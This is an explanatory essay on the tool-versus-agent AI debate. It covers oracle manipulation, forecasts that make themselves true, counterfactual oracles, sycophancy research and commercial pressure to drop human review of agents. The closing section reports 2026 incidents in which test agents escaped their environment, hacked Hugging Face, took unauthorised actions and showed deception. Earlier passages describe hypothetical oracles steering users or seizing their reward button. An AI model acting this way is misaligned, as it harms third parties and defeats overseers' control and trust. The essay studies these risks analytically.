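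Karnofsky had also become less pessimistic about plans that people can't test as they go. He had read about many philanthropists and others who seemed to have achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning, though he still considered feedback very valuable. He remained interested in evidence. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), recorded after he had joined Anthropic, he names gathering data about what advanced AI can do as one way a leading AI company can reduce risk.

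### Would Friendliness research become obsolete?

Karnofsky expected a tool-AGI to make earlier work on Friendliness obsolete, but he thought narrower programs were even more likely to do so first. In the emails with Tallinn, he imagined a "philosopher AI", superhuman at philosophy and nothing else, which could quickly reproduce and surpass whatever the institute had found. He thought that, as a general rule, people who develop knowledge nobody can use until the distant future are probably wasting their time, because by then somebody will have built a much more efficient way to produce it.

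Tallinn accepted that this could happen but wanted a plausible account of how. An asteroid could hit the earth that afternoon, he wrote, but nobody should assume that it will. The developers of narrow AI he had met were usually unaware of the safety problem, and those who knew of it had often learned of it through the institute. He conceded that Friendliness research would probably not help much once somebody had a working Google Maps AGI. He thought the research was valuable because it made it more likely that somebody would build a Friendly AI first.

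Yudkowsky challenged the idea, which Tallinn had not, that a tool would need no Friendliness specialists. He compared it to thinking that an expert who uses machine learning to increase sales of oranges could not do the same for bananas. Tools and agents both need a model of the world and some way to identify the user within it. He would want nearly the same team to build a tool, with less emphasis on the mathematics of programs that reason about themselves. He considered the philosopher AI as hard to make as a Friendly AI, because anyone who had one could ask it which AI to build. Deep Blue's programmers did not know the winning moves, but they understood exactly what kind of work the program was doing to find them, and nobody understands philosophy well enough to program a philosopher AI that way.

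These replies defend the specialists better than the research, because the institute could train people whose skills every AGI project will need and still publish theories that nobody will ever use. In the 2012 post, Karnofsky gave a second estimate of over 90%, for the probability that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals will turn out to be essentially nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. One reason was that developers often can't separate intelligence from helpfulness. He thought the only way to judge Siri's intelligence was to see how well it helped people. Any successful attempt to build an AGI might therefore produce Friendliness too.

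The 2023 discussion includes some evidence for this idea. Nate Soares of MIRI had illustrated the problem with the story of Mickey Mouse, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. A broom that maximises the probability of a full cauldron would never stop pouring. One participant observed that ChatGPT brings a good deal of common sense to most requests and doesn't take them too literally, which the story would not lead one to expect. The same participant warned of other risks, such as an AI seeking power or only pretending to share its developers' goals. Systems like ChatGPT suggest that understanding what people mean can come with general ability, but they don't show that a system will always act on that understanding.

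### A safe tool in the wrong hands

In May 2011, two days before he first compared such a program to Google Maps, Karnofsky told Tallinn that it would be "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about a program with strange goals of its own, and he thought the first reckless and unethical person to switch one on would probably succeed. His pseudocode turns any request into a scoring rule and has no step for refusing, so somebody who asked how to become powerful would get instructions, perhaps including designs for new weapons.

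Tallinn concluded that they roughly agreed that the Google Maps AGI was not safe, because the risk of misuse, through malice or a mistake, was too high. Karnofsky replied that it depended on the user. According to Karnofsky and Tallinn, he said it would be dangerous if the user were greedy or malicious, and safe if the user had good intentions and was willing to let others impose checks and balances. He didn't think Friendliness research would help, because a malicious user would ignore it. He left this warning out of his discussion of tools in the 2012 post. There he wrote instead about programmers who might launch an agent to gain power, and he recommended security measures to stop them.

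The concession limits his claim that tools are safer but does not refute it. A tool still looks safer than an agent that simply obeys its owner, because such an agent is just as open to misuse and might also do harm that the owner never intended. But the makers of a Friendly AGI would design it to serve what humans in general want, and if they succeeded, it would not help one person take over the world.

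Whether a tool is safer than an attempt at a Friendly agent depends on how likely the attempt is to fail. If Karnofsky's estimate of 90% is right, a tool is safer unless its own chance of ending in catastrophe is at least as high. If careful builders could reduce the failure rate of Friendly agents to 30%, a tool would be safer only if its chance of catastrophe were below 30%. That chance would depend heavily on who owns the first tool and who can stop them.

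## Could a powerful tool do harm by answering alone?

Yudkowsky and Tallinn expected trouble from a very powerful tool even if its owner was honest and careful and the tool only put answers on a screen. The trouble would come from the way the program finds and explains its plans, the effect of a prediction on the people who read it, and the calculation itself.

Even researchers who want to build AI that is not an agent accept part of this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes such a system, grants that an oracle affects the world through its users and so may be viewed as an agent that acts indirectly. A railway timetable would also be an agent by that standard, so calling an oracle an agent doesn't tell us much about whether it is dangerous. It is more useful to ask how an answer could do damage that the user did not want and would not notice in time.

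### How the search shapes the plan

Karnofsky's pseudocode scores every possible action, which no real program can do. Yudkowsky expected a real program to find, at best, a good answer to a general problem, and the details of that answer would depend partly on which answers the program could reach easily.

A user who checks only the goal therefore misses other things that determine the plan. A city council might ask a program for a cheap way to halve road deaths within ten years. One plan is to rebuild the worst junctions, and another is to let the main bridge decay so that fewer people drive. If both score well, the council gets whichever plan the program happens to find first, even if that is the bridge plan.

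In chapter ten of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a powerful search may find a plan that meets the user's criterion in a way nobody intended, as in the bridge example. He also argued that a sophisticated search needs a plan for its own work, covering where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. The search for a good plan may turn up one that involves acquiring more computers or preventing people from interrupting the work. A program that carried out such a plan would be acting as an agent before it had given the user an answer.

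These two dangers call for different precautions. The bridge plan harms nobody until the council follows it, so Karnofsky's advice to read a plan before acting on it applies. Reading the plan doesn't protect against a search that does harm while it is still running, but such a search needs some means of acting, such as a network connection or permission to start other programs. Within the limits Karnofsky set for his program, the search could do little more than reorder its own calculations, though developers would have a reason to loosen those limits.

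### Plans that nobody can check

Yudkowsky doubted that reading a plan would be enough. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he imagined an oracle that names a DNA sequence and claims the resulting protein will cure cancer. If a user asks why, the answer depends on how the protein folds, and he wrote that people could not verify the folding themselves.

People don't always need to follow the reasoning to check an answer, however. A laboratory can make the protein and test it, anyone can try a proposed solution on a Rubik's Cube, and a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line. Checking is hardest for plans that take years or can't be undone. The only full test of such a plan is to carry it out, so the user has to rely heavily on the explanation.

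The obvious remedy is to score plans higher if the user can understand them. Yudkowsky answered with an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will inevitably die soon, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient kills himself, so the prediction comes true, the disease is gone and the treatment costs nothing.

Changing what the program maximises does not easily solve this. If programmers score the accuracy of what the user comes to believe, the answer above scores well. If they score only the final outcome, a useful lie may score higher than the truth. If they score the user's happiness, the highest-scoring answer may be one that persuades him to take drugs. All three scores depend on how the user reacts to the answer, and Armstrong had the same worry about summaries designed to win approval.

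One commenter suggested replacing the user, inside the program's model of the world, with an imaginary person who always obeys. The program would work out which instructions produce the best result with this person and show them to the real user. Persuasion wouldn't improve the result, because the imaginary person would follow any instruction anyway. Yudkowsky called the suggestion ingenious in a certain sense, but asked how the program would report the instructions and their reasons, and whether anyone would check for differences between this model and one with the real user. Those differences could be serious. For example, the program might recommend a pill every four hours for a year because the imaginary patient would take every dose, but a real patient would forget some.

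### Flattery in systems that only answer

Chatbots provide some evidence about what happens when approval shapes the answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give sycophancy as a present-day example of AI that departs from what its developers intend. A sycophantic chatbot tends to go along with what the user seems to believe or want at the expense of sound judgment.

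*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 tests on medical and mathematical questions, in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. Training models to sound warm raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.60 percentage points, and by 10.98 points when the user had stated a belief, according to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

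Users are poor judges of sycophancy because they tend to like it. In experiments described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use them again, and their own views became more extreme and more certain. *SWAY* (2026), which develops a measure of sycophancy, cites similar findings that sycophancy makes people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. Developers may therefore be wrong to treat user satisfaction as a sign that a tool's explanations are good.

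A second model may not reliably check the explanations, because models are also easily misled by bad reasons. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested this by adding wrong suggestions to probability questions. Average performance fell by 11% and 7% relative to the normal level in two of the three conditions, and by 34% when the suggestion came with a misleading justification that a model had written.

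Researchers don't agree on what sycophancy is or what causes it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers define it loosely and can't clearly separate it from personalisation, which users may want. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that a model may use what the user asserts much as it uses other information in the conversation, but give it too much weight. If so, suppressing sycophancy may also make the model worse at taking in facts.

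These results support Yudkowsky's worry that a system can mislead people just by answering them. They don't show that chatbots plan to manipulate anybody, and most of the errors are far less serious than the disasters he had in mind. Chatbots also lack the fixed reporting procedure that Karnofsky specified. Still, they are the answering systems that companies have built, and companies have a commercial reason to please their users.

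### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast that a bank will fail can help cause the failure, because depositors who read it may withdraw their money. Researchers call a prediction performative when it can affect what it predicts. Such predictions create a problem even for a program scored only on accuracy.

The usual way to reward accuracy is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true beliefs, as long as the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. One such rule is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The score is never above zero, and higher scores are better. Developers train large language models to predict text by minimizing the negative of this score.

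Suppose that announcing a 50% chance of some event makes the event 50% likely, and that announcing 95% makes it 95% likely. Both forecasts are accurate. Their expected scores are:

- for 50%: 0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69
- for 95%: 0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05 = −0.20

A program that maximises its score will announce 95% and so make the event nearly certain. The rule rewards outcomes that are easy to predict, whether they are good or bad. If announcing 5% made the event 5% likely, that forecast would also score −0.20.

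Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run. If the newspaper announces a probability *p*, the actual probability of a run is *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). Three announcements are accurate: 10%, 60% and 90%. They call these fixed points, because the forecast still holds after people have reacted to it. Applying the logarithmic score to their formula gives these results:

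| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | −0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.25 |

The accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same score, although the depositors would much prefer the first. An announcement of about 97% scores best, even though it is slightly inaccurate. A program that maximised this score would exaggerate the danger, and a bank run would usually follow.

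The exaggeration also occurs with other formulas. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly zero. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, using a different scoring rule. The announced probabilities differed from the resulting ones by an average straight-line distance of 0.10. For questions with only two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the gap as small as one likes, but only by making accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the gap in general.

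Whether a real system would behave like this depends on how developers train it. A model that learns from old records can't improve its score by changing them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that such a system keeps answering as if its answers had no influence, even after people start to use them. The incentive to influence outcomes appears when developers keep rewarding the system for outcomes that its own answers have affected. In the paper's example, a trusted program predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. The prediction causes the company to go bankrupt, and the program earns full reward.

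Developers can avoid the incentive to steer events. Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that adjust the forecast to match the outcome while treating the outcome as fixed. Under suitable conditions, these methods lead to a fixed point. The program then has no incentive to favor one fixed point over another, but it may still settle on the forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that an oracle report a set of estimates in such cases instead of choosing one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having several predictors compete, so that one's gain is another's loss.

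People can also test for the problem directly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests telling a model that its developers will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model that tends to name very simple experiments may be choosing predictions that are easy to fulfil.

### What happens while the machine calculates

In the telephone call of May 2011, Tallinn said that the makers of an oracle would have to ensure that it did not turn the entire planet into "computronium", matter arranged to perform computations, to find or test an answer. Inspecting the answer could not prevent this harm, because it would happen before the oracle gave one.

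A week later Tallinn turned the worry into a test for anyone with a seemingly safe design. He asked what the oracle would do if given a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP. This famous computer science problem is about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Tallinn assumed that the oracle would prefer a future in which the question had been answered, that it would contain powerful parts working towards that future, and that it might know the laws of physics better than people do. He asked what mechanism would guarantee that the calculation had no harmful side effects.

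According to Karnofsky and Tallinn, Karnofsky answered only that the question sounded reasonable for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe. He could have added that his pseudocode has no preference about the future. It works through a list on the hardware it already has, and if the question is too hard, it prints a poor answer or runs until somebody switches it off. To do harm, the program would need both a reason to seek more computing power and a way to get it.

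A commenter under Yudkowsky's reply similarly argued that programmers can define a program's goal entirely in terms of variables inside the calculation, then copy the values to a screen. He said such a program would not even protect the computer it runs on, because destroying the computer does not change the mathematical result. Someone objected that the screen is part of the real world. The commenter replied that programmers do not have to include the link between the variables and the screen in the program's goal.

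That answer is good for a program with a fixed procedure but weaker for one that plans its own research, as Bostrom imagined, because the plan may include obtaining computers and time. Tallinn thought that any powerful optimiser, and each of its parts, should aim for a good enough result instead of the maximum and should interact with its environment as little as possible. He expected both requirements to be hard to meet, partly because a program that maximises something is simpler to write than one that stops at a good enough result.

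### Aiming AIXI at the world

Karnofsky's proposal to print and inspect AIXI's policy tested these worries on a precise design. At each step, Hutter's AIXI receives sense data, such as the pixels from a camera, and part of the data is a reward signal. It then chooses an output in this way:

1. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, given its earlier outputs.
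2. It gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit of length halving the weight.
3. It uses the weighted programs to predict what it would sense after each possible series of outputs.
4. It chooses the output that leads to the highest expected total reward.

No computer can carry out these steps exactly, but they show why Yudkowsky thought nobody could aim AIXI at anything except its own sense data. Programmers can replace the reward with any other quantity they can calculate from that data. But they can't tell AIXI to cure cancer, because the formula contains nothing that stands for patients or tumours.

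If the camera points at a hospital ward and the programmers give a high score to images of healthy patients, hanging a photograph of healthy patients in front of the lens scores as well as curing the real ones. Yudkowsky thought this problem was unsolved even for a very simple world. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. He wrote that nobody could specify a program that would reliably try to make gliders, even with unlimited computing power, without deciding in advance how the program must represent its world. A reader proposed solutions for cases where the programmers know the grid's rules, or at least know that the world is a grid of this kind. The reader conceded that there was a problem if the programmers knew only what gliders look like, because an AI can influence appearances.

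Another commenter thought AIXI was much easier to inspect than Yudkowsky had claimed. The programs it uses to make predictions are ordinary code, so people could read the leading ones and reject any they couldn't understand. They could also sample the futures that AIXI expects. If its data included all of Wikipedia, it could show likely future versions of Wikipedia, which would reveal a good deal about the effects of a policy. This is a useful correction, though the commenter admitted that the programs, being so short, would probably be very obscure. Rejecting the obscure ones might mean rejecting the best predictors.

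If people could read the policy, they would notice the photograph in front of the lens. Yudkowsky's objection therefore shows that Karnofsky would need a better way to state goals, but not that inspection is useless. Yudkowsky said that AIXI's difficulties were not universal and that somebody might develop a superhuman planning oracle whose thoughts people could interpret, though he expected this to be hard at the very least.

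He had also written that Hutter realised, after discussions with people from the institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. A reader asked Hutter, who denied saying this. The argument does not depend on Hutter's agreement, since an agent that maximises a signal has a reason to control its source. But it applies to an AIXI that can act. If AIXI only printed its policy, a plan to seize the button would warn its users, provided that somebody could read it.

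### Oracles with nothing to gain from manipulation

An oracle confined to a box can still give harmful answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom to support the point that isolation offers little safety if the oracle's goals conflict with those of its users. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried instead to remove the oracle's incentive to manipulate people. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent and wanted to escape, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it.

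Their first design is the counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody would ever read the answer. It works as follows:

1. Somebody asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle produces an answer, and a random draw decides what happens to it.
3. Usually, the operators switch the oracle off with no reward and only then read the answer.
4. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.

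The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. But its answers describe a world in which nobody has seen them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if the prediction stayed hidden. If the prediction became public, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 when the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. For that company, the only public prediction that would have come true was 10.5.

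For some questions, people want to know what would happen if nobody saw the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future dangers hopes the warning will turn out false because people act on it. A counterfactual oracle can describe the danger as it would be without the warning. The paper also proposes a variant that hides answers only in the oracle's planning model, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

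The counterfactual oracle is less suited to judging plans. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that if somebody asks whether a medical treatment will work, the answer is useful only if people test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world where people have read the second one's answer.

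Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe in advance, such as yes and no. It can help with questions whose answers are hard to score. To find the most promising research project on a list, for example, its owners could fund the project it names and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The short list of answers prevents long manipulative messages, but the oracle can still make its answer come true. If it names a share that will rise, investors may buy the share because the oracle named it, and so push up the price.

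The oracle must also care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are each harmless. Two oracles could do the same together. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 different answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half, but this is safe only if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Detailed plans like those Karnofsky wanted from his tool would often be too long for this method and impossible to check in pieces.

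Some readers of Yudkowsky's reply thought that all such precautions addressed the wrong kind of system. One said that Yudkowsky still seemed to be talking about agents, while a tool was a decision aid, such as a route planner or a program that suggests a diagnosis. Another complained that he had dismissed a vast range of possible tools because he found danger in a small part of it. This reader pointed out that Google Maps already exists and does not do original research or write its own code.

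They were right about Google Maps and many other useful programs. But Karnofsky had told Tallinn that his tool could design superweapons and cure every disease. No route planner can do anything close to that, so the good record of Google Maps is weak evidence that such a powerful program could search for plans and explain them without the problems Yudkowsky described.

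## Would people leave a tool as a tool?

Suppose somebody overcame these problems and built a very powerful planning program that explains its plans honestly and does nothing else. Its owner could still connect it to something that carries the plans out. Karnofsky expected people to do this only once they were very confident it was safe. Tallinn thought they would be tempted much earlier, because connecting it is easy and would give them an advantage over competitors. Companies have since built and sold many agents, so there is now evidence on this part of the dispute.

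### The master program

Tallinn made the argument on 13 May 2011, in reply to Karnofsky's example of a machine that only makes forecasts. If the machine can't predict what changes to its own code would do, he wrote, it is not really more powerful than its makers. If it can predict this and makes the changes, the result is the usual runaway self-improvement. Karnofsky's machine fit neither case, because it might be able to improve itself but would not.

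Tallinn thought such a machine was inherently unstable, because somebody could turn it into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. The master program would work like this:

1. It asks the forecasting machine which available action would do most for the goal.
2. It carries out that action.
3. It asks again, and continues for as long as it runs.

His example was a master program that repeatedly queries the forecasting machine for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The master program needs no intelligence, because the forecasting machine supplies it all. Turning Karnofsky's pseudocode into such a program would take only one changed line and a loop around the whole program. Two days later, Tallinn added that the master program could also request improvements to the machine's code and install them, which would bring back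 runaway self-improvement.

Karnofsky agreed that adding the loop would probably be enough, though he wasn't certain, because a program that can only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied person. His main answer was that people would have no motive to add it. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car's controls was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person" (Karnofsky and Tallinn). Several companies have since had enough motive to build self-driving cars.

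On 25 May Tallinn suggested that if several groups owned such programs, each would be under enormous pressure to make its own the most powerful. Each group would improve its program's predictions, try to sabotage its rivals' programs, and reduce the time its own program spent waiting for a human. Cutting the waiting time matters most for this dispute, because a program that never waits for a human is an agent.

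Karnofsky accepted that the pressure would exist but didn't think it was very relevant, because he expected the first reckless owner to win before there was a long competition. He thought even this owner would keep the program as a tool. A greedy owner might have the program improve its own prediction function several times, but would then have it display a plan for taking over the world. Such a person would especially not want a program that rewrites itself beyond recognition and acts on its own. With a week's lead, the owner would have time to read the plan before acting on it.

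This is a good argument about one owner with an overwhelming lead, but it doesn't apply to several owners with similar programs, who can't count on having a week to spare. At the end of the exchange, Tallinn gave less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a tool without side effects and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI.

### The race for power

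By 2012 people had told Karnofsky that teams would build agents to gain power quickly and get ahead of each other. He replied in his LessWrong post that this would not support the institute's programme even if it were true. He argued that it is conventional wisdom not to let a computer act in the world before being very sure that it will do more good than harm. A programmer who launches an agent to gain power is deliberately ignoring this advice, and would also ignore any theory of Friendliness, because applying it would almost certainly slow the project greatly. Karnofsky concluded that the right response was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents, and that developing theories or raising awareness would not help.

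The argument works for somebody who doesn't care about safety at all, but less well for developers who want to be careful but can't let themselves fall far behind their competitors. They might well use a theory of Friendliness that delayed them by a week, but abandon one that delayed them by two years. So safety methods can still be useful in a race, but it becomes important that they add little delay.

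Karnofsky also described the launch as a single reckless decision. A company can instead let a program act in small matters, see that nothing goes wrong, and then extend its permissions, much as a system administrator gradually stops requiring approval for a script's proposals. None of these steps has to look reckless. Karnofsky had allowed for this kind of gradual change in data collection.

### Human review as the slowest step

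In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that ordinary commercial motives would be enough to make people prefer agents. His economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that stay the same limit the overall gain.

Suppose a program takes 50 minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. The program then gets faster, but the check still takes 10 minutes.

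| Speed of the program | Program's time | Total time with the check | Share of the time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 17% |
| 10 times faster | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 67% |
| 100 times faster | 0.5 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 95% |

An owner who keeps the check can't finish the work more than six times as fast as at the start, however fast the program becomes. A competitor who has the fastest program and drops the check finishes 21 times as fast as an owner who keeps it. So the temptation to drop the check grows as the program improves, even if the check stays just as useful.

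Gwern's own example was high-frequency trading. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast. He thought this helped explain the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital. Such firms can't involve many people in each decision without trading too slowly, so when something goes wrong it is hard to find the fault before the losses grow.

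People may also stop improving the results. In advanced chess, where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked from several moves the program suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. By the time he wrote, the humans mainly prepared openings before the game. A supervisor who rarely has to correct a program also loses the skill to do so, like a driver who always follows the navigation system.

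Gwern acknowledged that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thought the pressure to adopt them would always be there. Its strength depends on how much mistakes cost and who pays for them. Suppose one job in 200 contains an error that costs €5,000, and a €10 check on each job always catches it. Without checks, errors cost an average of €25 per job, so checking saves money overall. But if the owner bears only a quarter of the damage and other people bear the rest, errors cost the owner €6.25 per job, which is less than the price of the check. Owners may therefore stop supervising a program well before doing so is good for everyone else.

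### Choosing data, experiments and computation

Gwern's other argument, which he considered more important, was that agents would be more intelligent than tools, so even people who wanted only good answers would have a reason to prefer them. He began with a short proof that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided that it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, which it does as well as a tool, and it can do better when other actions help.

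The advantage can be large when a program chooses its own data. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it receives results from tests at random temperatures, it will need on the order of a thousand before two are likely to fall close enough on either side of the melting point. If it chooses the temperatures, it can test 500 degrees first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests are enough, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves less than one. In general, reducing the error to a fraction ε of the range takes a number of tests proportional to 1/ε if the temperatures are random and to log(1/ε) if the program chooses them. Gwern cites a result of this form from research on active learning, in which a program selects the examples it will learn from.

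Some skills are nearly impossible to learn from data somebody else collected. A record of random movements by a robot arm will probably contain no successful grips, because a grip requires a long, precise series of movements. A program that controls the arm can try its best guess, learn from the result and try again. Gwern also pointed to AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that never appeared in the human games.

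Gwern extended the argument to choices inside the program. Neural networks often do better when they can choose which parts of an image or sentence to focus on and how long to work on a hard case. Programs can also choose the examples that another network trains on, or design the network itself. He admitted that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, but he expected their advantage to grow as computers improved.

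Much of this evidence concerns choices that a tool could also make under Karnofsky's definition. A program that spends longer on the blurred corner of a photograph does not act on the world, and AlphaGo played against itself on a simulated board. Karnofsky made a similar point about chess. His definition and Gwern's argument conflict only when a program needs something from outside, such as new measurements. Even then, a tool could propose each of the ten melting tests and wait for a person to approve it. It would learn just as much from each test but take longer, so in such cases the objection to tools is again that human review is slow, rather than that tools are less intelligent.

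The gap is wider when a program needs millions of trials, because nobody can approve them one at a time. Even then, people could approve a series of experiments in advance and set limits on it. Gwern's list of further reading includes a 2019 report in which Eric Drexler argues that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency. If agents do turn out to be more intelligent, people will have a stronger reason to build them, but their intelligence would not show whether they are safe.

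### From chatbots to agents

In 2012 people mostly knew AI as tools such as Google Search and Siri. The chatbots of 2023 were far more general but still mostly produced text. That year, some forum writers looked back on the old debate and thought both sides had been partly wrong. One had expected that capable systems would need agency, and was surprised by how capable systems with so little of it had become. The success of training models to predict existing text counts against a strong version of Gwern's argument about intelligence. Another writer still expected agents by default, and said he would consider himself very wrong if, in five years, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete and nobody had coordinated to keep them that way.

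People were already putting language models inside programs that let the models act, and these programs closely resemble the one Tallinn described. A short program sends the user's request to the model, runs the command the model returns, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model for the next command. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is finished or somebody stops the program.

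Tallinn's master program had a measurable goal, but users of these agents describe what they want in ordinary language. One participant in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* observed that getting such a system to do what its user intends seemed, with some caveats, about as hard as stating the intention in plain English. That was encouraging, but the agents of 2023 could not do very much.

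Agents became common in programming first. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that showed signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Users of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

The evaluation organisation METR rates AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites a METR finding that a model had a 50% success rate on tasks of nearly five hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considered its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

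Agents usually work for much shorter periods in practice. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code ran before it stopped or the user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds, and only one run in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's, because METR reports how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs. METR also tests models without human interaction or real consequences, while Claude Code often pauses to ask its user a question.

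The longest runs nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggested that they got shorter partly because the number of users had doubled, and partly because people had gone back from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

### How closely people supervise agents

Claude Code's default setting fits Karnofsky's idea of a tool fairly well, because it asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. To avoid the requests, users can confine the agent to a restricted environment, which takes effort to set up and maintain, or turn off all permission requests, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Anthropic presents auto mode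 as a safer way to skip the requests.

In Anthropic's autonomy study, new users let Claude Code proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions or more did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.) The two trends are compatible, because people who approve every command have less need to interrupt than people who let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong.

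This is still supervision, but Karnofsky had in mind a user who reads a plan before anything happens. A user who interrupts an agent has to notice the problem first, and by then the agent may have already done the damage. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of their files, but people can't undo an email or a payment that way.

The figures fit Gwern's prediction that people would get rid of slow human checks, but even very experienced users kept some form of approval in more than half their sessions. The longest runs also lengthened gradually rather than jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that the models could already handle more independence than people gave them. However, Anthropic studied only its own product, and people who use agents for other work may supervise them more or less closely.

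### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not told them to attack the company. It later described their actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. The agents ran mainly on an internal research prototype, not a publicly available model.

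Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed incidents involving its own models. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reports that the company blamed failures in its testing environments, while security experts saw a wider need for better controls on what agents can access. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British safety evaluation that found agents using models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online.

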